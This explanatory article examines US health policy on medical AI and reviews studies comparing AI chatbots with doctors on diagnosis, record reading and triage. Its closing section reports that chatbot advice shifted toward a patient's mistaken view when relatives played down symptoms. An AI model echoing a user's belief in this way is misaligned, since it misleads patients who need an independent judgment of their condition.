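On 1 October 2026, two days after Kennedy's speech, the FDA published its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency aims to finish its guidance on AI-enabled devices and to draft guidance on generative AI. These plans could slip, since the guidance on AI-enabled devices was already on the FDA's second-tier list for 2026. Even if the agency meets its target, it would have issued only draft guidance on chatbots by the end of September 2027, and final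 guidance would come later.

### How Medicare is starting to pay for AI

CMS has moved faster than the FDA, though mostly on other kinds of care. Medicare usually pays doctors and hospitals for their services. A program that checks on a patient every day does not fit that system well because there may be no appointment to bill for. When HHS asked for comments on AI in health care, hospitals complained that Medicare's payment rules were too narrow for many of the available tools, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026). One result is that hospitals have spent their AI budgets on administration, where the savings are more reliable.

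The main attempt to fix this is ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a ten-year experiment that CMS announced in December 2025 and launched in July 2026. More than 150 organisations are taking part. It covers diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease, obesity, depression and anxiety. A company that manages patients' blood pressure, for example, gets regular payments that depend on results rather than the number of consultations. If software does most of the work at lower cost, the company can keep the difference, so it has a strong reason to use AI.

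CMS expanded the experiment two weeks before the summit. From 2027 it will add conditions including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorder and tobacco cessation (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reported that officials also want other insurers to adopt compatible arrangements.

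Most patients in ACCESS already have a diagnosis, and the company's job is to control the disease, which is different from a chatbot disputing the diagnosis. The motives also differ. Kennedy talked about freeing patients from experts, while Carlton hoped to see by December 2028 that technology could have a "massively deflationary impact on healthcare costs". She called paying technology companies as well as clinicians a "paradigm shift".

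Carlton also asked when Medicare, which pays only for what is "reasonable and necessary" for medical care, should pay for things that general AI apps already offer cheaply. ChatGPT can give second opinions, for example, and OpenAI includes its health feature in the free plan, so Kennedy's favourite use of AI may be the one that least needs Medicare funding.

In November 2026 CMS published an eight-page roadmap for AI in clinical care. It proposed paying by results for AI that helps with chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, and extending ACCESS to primary care. CMS would also work with states on new payment methods in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Bettelheim described the proposals as the administration's most concrete steps yet towards making AI a form of care that insurance covers. That could eventually make an AI system the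 first point of contact in some settings.

CMS wants AI to be "better than today", which is a much lower bar than being better informed than any doctor. Care today includes late diagnoses, long waits and patients who see nobody, and CMS argues that officials should weigh the risks of AI, such as invented answers and bias, against those failures. An AI could meet this standard in a county with no specialist and fail it in a university hospital. The standard is a sensible way to decide whether to use a tool, but it does little to help a patient who already has a good doctor decide whom to believe when the doctor and the AI disagree.

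CMS also changed some payment rules. It recognised software as a medical service for Medicare payment in November, and it clarified in its physician payment rule how AI could support Medicare's annual wellness visits. Officials are still working out what some AI services are worth. Medicare could overpay if they keep basing rates on a doctor's labour for work that software now does in seconds.

### Gleason and the chatbot companies

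Some of Kennedy's officials seem to want to go further than the published policies do. Amy Gleason's best-documented work is the campaign to get medical records into patients' apps, but the article that the Cicero Institute reposted places her among a group of officials who are preparing for AI to diagnose illness and prescribe medicine "with limited or no human oversight". CMS's more cautious roadmap would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy only if the evidence supports it.

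Medicare officials have been talking to several medical chatbot companies, Perrone reported. Officials and companies planned their campaign for health apps in a Slack workspace that CMS managed, according to KFF Health News. Such contacts make it easier for the companies to shape the rules before patients and doctors see a draft, although regulators have to talk to the companies they deal with, and doing so is not a decision to pay for anything.

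### Utah's AI prescriptions are a state experiment

One of the companies in those Medicare talks is behind a programme in Utah that uses AI to renew prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the programme covers nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A renewal is a fairly modest form of prescribing, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

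The state went further on 5 October with the start of a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician checks the decisions afterwards, and then reviews a weekly sample.

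For the first 100 patients, the AI drafts prescriptions for a doctor to approve, and it prescribes independently from patient 101. The staged review should catch common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. Even if physicians found no serious errors among all 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream but would be alarming for blood thinners, so a good result in this pilot would not justify much wider prescribing.

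Doctors disagree about how much checking such systems need. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, argued at the September event that even a refill can require judgement. A patient may have a new tremor that makes the old prescription unsafe, and an AI that never sees the patient will miss it. Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine questioned the general assumption that a clinician should always be involved, saying that reviewing every AI decision can cause needless delay where the AI has already proved reliable, as in some image analysis. Utah's approach partly addresses both concerns by reducing review as the system builds a record. It does not solve Ehrenfeld's problem, because a physician who reviews the AI's decisions later may not see the tremor either.

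Both programmes are Utah's decisions. States license doctors and control who may prescribe, so Utah did not need HHS approval to try an AI prescriber. The state's permission does not settle whether the FDA regards the software as a device. Federal officials are interested in such experiments, though. Carlton told the September audience that state pilots were one way to evaluate riskier uses of AI, according to Fierce Healthcare. CMS also wants national standards so that developers do not face different rules in every state. Such standards could make experiments like Utah's a model for the whole country, or make them harder to run.

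### How far the speech went beyond policy

Kennedy wants patients to have their full records on their phones and to use AI to understand them, which was already policy. HHS had been working on access to the records since July 2025, and it added AI guidance based on those records to its strategy that December. The FDA's January guidance also gives some support to his enthusiasm for doctors using AI.

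Kennedy went beyond policy when he ranked AI above every doctor. CMS asks only that AI improve on current care, and the FDA is still working out how to test chatbots. Policy gives even less support to the view, attributed to Altman, that doctors commit malpractice if they don't check AI, because the administration has taken care not to require anyone to adopt the technology. The FDA is also concerned that patients who use AI to fact-check experts may not notice when the AI is wrong.

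HHS agencies have acted on medical AI since 29 September, but the main steps continued earlier work. The FDA's October plan to draft guidance on generative AI followed its August discussion paper. CMS's November roadmap built on ACCESS, and Carlton had used the phrase "better-than-today standard" almost three weeks before Kennedy spoke. The roadmap's proposed payments are for managing and preventing disease, and a second opinion on a diagnosis does not obviously fit either category. The FDA's draft guidance could matter more to Kennedy's idea if the agency uses it to define when a chatbot that advises patients becomes a medical device.

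## Is AI better informed than any doctor?

The answer depends on the kind of information. To advise a patient well, a doctor has to know medicine and what is in the patient's record, and find out the rest by asking questions and examining the patient. AI can very probably draw on more medical knowledge than any individual doctor has. It can also process far more of a record than a doctor has time to read, although how reliably is less clear. But a chatbot has no findings from a physical examination unless somebody examines the patient and types them in.

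### Knowledge of medicine

Researchers can't test everything a doctor knows, so they usually test diagnosis. They give doctors and an AI the same written cases, and other doctors mark the answers. In a well-known trial from 2024, Goh and colleagues gave six cases to 50 doctors. Doctors with ordinary resources scored 74%, those who could also consult OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

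A table accompanying the 2026 *Nature Medicine* comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists this trial alongside seven later comparisons. In one of them, McDuff and colleagues (2025) used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty internal medicine doctors listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each case they saw. Their lists included the right diagnosis 44.4% of the time without AI and 51.7% with help from a specially trained Google model. The model's own lists included it 59.1% of the time. OpenAI's later o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine doctors on 302 of those cases. McDuff's study had the same numbers of doctors and cases, so the doctors' score probably came from that study.

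The comparison closest to what Kennedy described used real patients. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024; final version in *Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models on written cases and then in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For 76 emergency patients, o1 and two senior doctors each gave a second opinion from the text in the record. Two other doctors graded the opinions without knowing which were the AI's. At triage, when staff first assess a patient, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service.

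The AI's lead shrank as more information came in. In an earlier version of the study, with 79 patients, o1 was 11 percentage points ahead of the better doctor at triage but only four points ahead at admission. Kennedy argued that AI wins because the patient's file is so thick, but in this study its advantage was largest at triage, when the file contained the least information. The researchers called the experiment a proof of concept because emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, rather than name the exact disease.

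On five written cases about treatment decisions, the o1 model scored 89% and doctors scored 34%. On six diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, although in the earlier version of the paper that difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed.

These studies don't quite show that AI is better informed than "any doctor in the country". The doctors in them were mostly generalists, and the cases ranged across medicine. A kidney specialist would presumably do better than an average internist on a kidney case, and nobody set out to find the best specialist for each disease. Kennedy's claim is easy to accept if he meant breadth of knowledge, because no human knows every specialty, but it remains open if he meant depth within one specialty. Models have also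 improved since these tests, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do.

But more knowledge doesn't guarantee safer advice. For the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 31 models 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their safety scores correlated only moderately with their scores on tests of medical knowledge.

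### What a written case has already done

Before an AI can solve a written case, a doctor has to question and examine the patient, choose tests, and leave out most of what turned out not to matter. If a doctor wrote up Ruth, the tired patient in Ohio, as a teaching case about an underactive thyroid, the write-up would probably mention that she always feels cold. In the clinic, she might not mention it unless somebody asked.

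*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on increasingly long opening excerpts from 50 *New England Journal* cases, all from after its training data ended. A typical case runs to about 1,080 words. Given roughly the first 40, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of cases, which shows how much the opening can reveal. Its first choice was right in only 12% of cases, so the rest of the text clearly mattered, but good guessing can raise the score when a test accepts ten answers.

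GPT-5 needed even less of the text to answer the treatment cases. It earned at least 80% of the available marks on four of five questions within about the first 40 words, and on three of them within the first ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers suspected that the questions contained the key details, or that the marking schemes rewarded plausible guesses.

Scores also depend on the marker. Buckley and colleagues had three leading AI models mark the same answers against the same scheme, and the average marks ranged from 57% to 74%. The team's own marker was another AI, trained to imitate doctors' marking, and it may have learned some of the doctors' leniency.

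The AI did better than doctors who were given the same tidy cases, so those results still count. But they are weaker evidence of how AI would perform in the clinic, where nobody has written up the case yet.

### The Emanuel and Khosla paper

The strongest published argument that AI is better than doctors appeared in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), six weeks before Kennedy spoke. Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist who later criticised Kennedy's remarks, wrote it with the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. They concluded that for cognitive medical tasks, AI alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care".

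Sources disagree about when the paper came out. Littrell placed it in September, but Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) discussed it on 19 August and said it had come out that Monday, the 17th. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) gives the same date, while Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives 14 August. The paper came out in August, most likely on the 17th.

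The authors argued that AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They based the first claim on Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that interviews patients by text. In 159 simulated consultations, assessors approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. AMIE also prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for doctors.

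They cited the o3 result for diagnosis and, for tests, a Microsoft system that worked through 56 difficult cases on a limited budget. The system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, at 19.1% lower cost, though the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Their evidence on chronic disease included a randomised trial with real patients, published in 2023. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

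The paper's more surprising claim is that a doctor who checks a superior AI will make its results worse. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that adding a human to an AI improved performance when the human was better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. Emanuel and his co-authors blamed people's tendency to overrule algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and the loss of skill from relying on a machine. They made an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably outperformed doctors there.

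The same doctor could improve a weaker AI's results but slightly worsen a stronger one's. For example, a doctor might correct 60% of an AI's mistakes but wrongly overrule 5% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 80 cases in 100 right, the doctor corrects 12 mistakes and wrongly changes 4 correct answers, which raises the total to 88. If the AI gets 95 right, the doctor corrects 3 and wrongly changes about 5, which lowers the total to 93. This result depends on the two assumed rates, and a doctor who overruled the AI only on strong evidence would still help.

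It is also awkward for Kennedy, because a patient who takes an AI second opinion back to the doctor creates the combination that the authors consider inferior to AI alone. That combination could still be better than the doctor alone, as it was in McDuff's study, but in Goh's trial, access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores.

The authors were selective about old evidence. According to epocrates, they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they cited Goh's result with GPT-4, which is also out of date. This is partly defensible, because if an old model beat doctors, a newer one probably would too, whereas an old model's failure is little evidence of how newer ones would do. That argument works for the claim that AI beats doctors, but less well for the claim that doctors make AI's answers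 worse, since doctors may have learned to use these tools better since 2024.

Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Neal Khosla wrote that Curai's founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work, according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. These interests are a reason to look carefully at which studies the authors cited, though they don't make those studies wrong.

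John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied in *Wired* that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that the AMA sees potential in AI only within a care plan that a physician governs. His objection, as Littrell reported it, is slightly off, because the AMIE study was both simulated and blinded. But it did not involve real patients, which is why the cardiologist Eric Topol called the paper's claim unproven. Emanuel largely agrees, telling Southwick that researchers have done few of the studies in real clinical situations. He attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment.

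Whyte told Axios that doing a diagnostic test does not by itself amount to practising medicine. That may be true, but the paper covers only cognitive tasks, and giving a patient a second opinion on a diagnosis is one of them.

### Six minutes and a thousand pages

Kennedy's figure of six minutes is far below the length of a typical visit. The average primary care visit lasts 18 minutes, according to *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*. Observers at the Veterans Health Administration timed 211 visits with 23 clinicians and found an average of 23.9 minutes in person (*Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*).

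Kennedy's figure of six minutes is wrong for the length of an appointment but roughly right for the time a doctor spends on the record, which is what matters for his argument. The veterans' clinicians spent 35% of an in-person visit on the record, or about eight minutes, including typing. In *Physicians’ Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools*, a survey of 302 doctors about heart failure care, most reported spending three to ten minutes in the record before a visit, and typically another one to five during it.

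A thousand pages is possible but not typical. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured the notes available to doctors when patients arrive at an emergency department. The abstract first put the length at 359 words, an obvious slip that the journal's *Correction to* the article (2024) changed to 58,662. The middle half of patients had between 12,615 and 162,775 words. (*Moby-Dick*, to which the title alludes, has a little over 200,000.)

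At 500 words a page, the typical file comes to about 117 pages, and a quarter of patients have more than about 325. Test results and medication lists would add to that, so some very sick patients surely reach a thousand pages. But Kennedy didn't need such an extreme example, because a doctor reading 250 words a minute would take almost four hours to read the typical patient's notes.

### Finding things in a long record

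An AI can process that much text far faster, but it may not summarize it faithfully. A summary can leave out something important or include something that isn't in the record. Omissions are probably harder for a patient to catch, because nothing in the summary looks wrong.

Ferber and colleagues (2026), whose study is also in the *Nature Medicine* table, came closest to comparing how well AI and doctors use patient records. They built a simulated emergency department from the records of 574 past patients, each with one of eight conditions. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview had to decide what to look up and which procedures to request. On the 311 cases that ten doctors also attempted, the AI diagnosed 87.8% correctly and the doctors 78.1%.

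The AI also requested more of the relevant procedures, 53.5% against 38.3%, but still missed nearly half. An AI with access to everything may still fail to request what it needs. The simulation was also fairly easy. It had only eight possible diagnoses, and the simulated patient's answers came from the hospital's discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis.

Newer benchmarks test record handling more directly. MedAgentBench gives an AI 300 tasks in a mock record system with 100 patients and more than 700,000 pieces of data. The AI reaches the records through FHIR, the same interface that patients' apps use. PhysicianBench has 100 longer tasks, adapted from real requests for specialist advice. They take 27 operations on average, and 670 checkpoints across the tasks help show whether an AI failed at finding the information, reasoning about it or acting on it.

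These are good tests of whether an AI can do a job with a record. To test Kennedy's claim, researchers would need to do something slightly different: give an AI a patient's whole history, ask for a second opinion, and count the important facts it missed or made up. None of the eight comparisons with doctors did this. Until someone does it with current models and long files, the safest conclusion is that AI reads more of the record than a hurried doctor and probably tells the patient something useful about it, but may not be better informed than a doctor who has spent an afternoon on the same file.

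Even small errors could matter. In a clinic study of AMIE, the system told a patient that an operation was still to come when it had already happened. A supervising doctor corrected it immediately. If an AI made the same mistake about gallbladder removal in a summary, the next doctor might think the patient still had a gallbladder.

### Questioning and examining the patient

AI has done well at interviewing actors playing patients. In the AMIE study cited in *JAMA*, Tu and colleagues (2025) had the system and 20 primary care doctors question actors by text. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78% of 159 scenarios, compared with 66% for the doctors. Saab and colleagues (2026) added skin photos, heart tracings and clinical documents. The AI, running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the right diagnosis among its top three 80% of the time, compared with 68% for 19 doctors. Liévin and colleagues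 (2026) tested care over several visits in 100 scenarios. Assessors judged 95% of the AI's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% for 21 doctors.

In all three studies, the doctors had to type to patients in a chat window. Chatbots normally work this way, but doctors usually learn from a patient's voice, how she walks in and what they feel when they press on her stomach.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) compared AMIE with doctors in a more natural setting. In the Google-funded study, 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, by then running on Gemini 2.5, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Doctors then saw the patients as usual. Eight weeks later, researchers reviewed the charts of the 98 who had kept their appointments to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list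 of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%.

Other doctors, who compared the two sets of diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing whose they were, found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans. The human doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The AI did not have the clear lead over doctors that it had in the simulations.

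Part of the reason is that the doctors had more information. AMIE had only the chat, while the doctors could examine the patient and open the record. They also received AMIE's transcript, although in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it. The result seems to me both impressive for an AI with so little information and evidence that the missing information is what makes a doctor's plan practical. An AI with the patient's record might well have done better.

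The cases were also fairly easy. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints and required a computer. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one. Patients using a chatbot at home have no doctor watching, and they often leave out information the AI needs.

In Nairobi, a clinical officer named Njeri listened to a baby's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She told a reporter that she would have missed it on any other day and credited an AI tool that checks her work, according to Michigan Public (2026). The AI helped, but a person had to examine the baby with a stethoscope to hear the sound.

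Landi reported an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. The estimate doesn't settle any of this because it isn't a trial of whether AI does the work better than a doctor. It also depends on how McKinsey decided that AI could perform a task. Even if it is accurate, it leaves about four-fifths of outpatient care to people.

### What happened to patients in Kenya

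Njeri's tool, AI Consult, was tested in a randomised trial in ordinary clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without the tool. The tool ran on GPT-4o, read the officer's notes during the visit and raised an alert if something looked wrong.

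*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, reported that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the randomised trial, expert reviewers were also more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI.

But the patients didn't clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a modest one is still possible.

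Sumant Ranji, a physician who replied to the *JAMA* paper, concludes that "the process improved, but the outcome did not" (*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*). That is a fair warning about studies that grade only diagnoses and plans. But most primary care patients get better whichever plan they receive, so any improvement in the plan is hard to detect two weeks later.

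The trial may also lend Emanuel some support. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged only 42 of the outputs unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the officers fully followed the advice in just 195 cases, and the experts judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 716. An AI acting alone might have done better than the officers did with its help, but the trial had no AI-only group.

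The study also did not include American doctors or patients who consulted the AI themselves. A trial that does might need to be very large. Simulations based on the early results suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

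## Do patients get good second opinions from chatbots?

Some patients do, but researchers have not shown that patients can rely on getting a good second opinion from a chatbot. In the best-known experiment, members of the public who used chatbots to work out what was wrong with a patient did worse than people who used a search engine or their own judgement. Those chatbots date from 2024, and studies of newer ones are more encouraging, particularly when the chatbot interviews the patient. Most of this research is about first opinions, because the participants had no doctor's diagnosis to check.

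### How many people ask

About one in four US adults use AI tools for health advice, according to a national poll cited in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). About six in ten of those users, or roughly 15% of all adults, do so to prepare for an appointment. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF survey in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

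A doctor can correct a chatbot's bad answer if the patient already has an appointment, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to make one may never see a doctor. Neither figure shows how many people want to check a diagnosis they already have, which is the use Kennedy was promoting.

### The Oxford experiment

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described an imaginary patient's symptoms, medical history and daily life, including irrelevant details.

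Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had listed the acceptable conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

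When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, nearly half of the control group did.

The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. Because the models were often wrong on their own, even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong idea of how urgently they needed help.

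The BMJ columnist Helen Salisbury compared the gap to that between a drug's effect in a test tube and its effect in a person. In *AI medical chatbots* (2026), she also wrote that chatbots dealing with real people reach the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases, but that figure is for the people's final answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. So about 26 percentage points were lost because the model did not get all the relevant information or misread it, and at least another 34 because the person did not accept a correct suggestion.

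### How a good answer gets lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Ruth, the tired patient in Ohio, might likewise never mention that she always feels cold.

Doctors are trained to ask about such things, and much of diagnosis depends on it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

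The way a patient phrases a question can also narrow the answer. Several Oxford participants asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a single term in the message, such as "pre-eclampsia", that was not central to the case. Ruth had a tumour removed in 2011, so she might well ask whether the cancer has come back. A chatbot could accurately explain how cancer causes tiredness without ever mentioning her thyroid.

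The patient then has to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Small changes in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

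Uploading her medical record would solve part of this problem, because Ruth would not have to remember her test results. But the record would not include symptoms she has never mentioned to anyone. She would also have to choose between the chatbot's explanation and that of a doctor she may have known for years, which is a harder choice than the Oxford participants faced.

The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened or confused.

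### Newer models, and chatbots that ask the questions

The Oxford team's web summary opens with the claim that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" (Bean and colleagues). The experiment tested models from 2024, so "still" is an overstatement. The team is more careful in the paper, where it accepts that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests but leaves open whether their users will do any better.

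A Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of the loss is avoidable. In it, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, mostly through follow-up questions, before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Their accuracy was 27.6% higher on average than the first version's. It mattered little whether the chatbot asked the standard questions that medical students learn or made up its own.

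The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis the person later reported getting from a health professional. In 517 cases, clinicians also made lists from the same transcripts, and the chatbot's were significantly more accurate. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions, and some of the reported diagnoses may have been wrong.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can get the relevant history from a patient. But the researchers scored the chatbot's list of conditions, not what the patient concluded from it, and the Oxford participants' accuracy fell even more at that stage. Ruth could get an excellent list of five conditions and still pick the wrong one.

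Two other trials come closer to repeating the Oxford experiment. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to its register entry, it compared a chatbot running on the Chinese model DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. Researchers in Lahore are recruiting for *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, which compares a standard chatbot with one redesigned to stop people leaving out symptoms and misreading the advice.

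### Do chatbots send people to hospital when they should?

Even a patient who only wants a second opinion on a diagnosis may be getting dangerously worse, so it matters that the chatbot judges urgency correctly.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's health feature soon after its January launch. The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance to get 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health chose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it recommended something less urgent than the emergency department.

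The 64 responses behind this result came from variations on two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors. The result therefore doesn't show that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies, as headlines suggested. Ramaswamy said that in cases like the asthma attack it seemed to be "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable", according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*.

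OpenAI welcomed the research but said people are meant to use the feature in a conversation, adding context through follow-up questions, not in a single exchange (DHInsights). The researchers answer that their cases were clearer and more complete than what real patients type, so the test was, if anything, too easy.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's side of this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the four basic emergency cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. The models under-rated the emergency in 17% of responses with the original instructions, and in 50% when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. But all of those answers told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24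 to 48 hours". Many also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present.

The 52% figure is therefore not the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It missed one of the same four cases in their basic version. The asthma result is still worrying, because someone who gets no relief from an inhaler might take "today" to mean this afternoon.

Other tests in 2026 found lower rates of missed emergencies and large differences between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. On the high-risk questions, GPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These percentages are imprecise because each is based on only 50 responses.

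*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases. They under-rated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. In 97% of all their mistakes, they recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Over-rating urgency is safer than under-rating it, but it wastes patients' time and money and causes them worry.

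The chatbots also rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies they missed. One participant in the Oxford study trusted a chatbot because "the AI seemed pretty confident", but confidence is evidently a poor sign that a chatbot is right.

### Does more of the record help?

The Mount Sinai experiment is directly relevant to Kennedy's argument because the researchers wrote each case both with and without findings such as test results and vital signs. Including the findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy on clear cases from 55% to 78%. Most of the benefit came from reassuring people who were not very ill. Among patients who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health sent 95% to a doctor without the findings and 34% with the findings.

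Including the findings did not help in emergencies. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 47% of emergencies without the findings and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In one case of a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the results had no bearing on the danger.

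### Agreeing with a mistaken patient

A second opinion is of little use if it only repeats what the patient already believes. A chatbot might do this because the patient's message is often its only evidence, and because developers train models partly on what users like.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether chatbot advice changed when a case included a line about family or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the line raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3% to 13%. It had no significant effect in clear cases.

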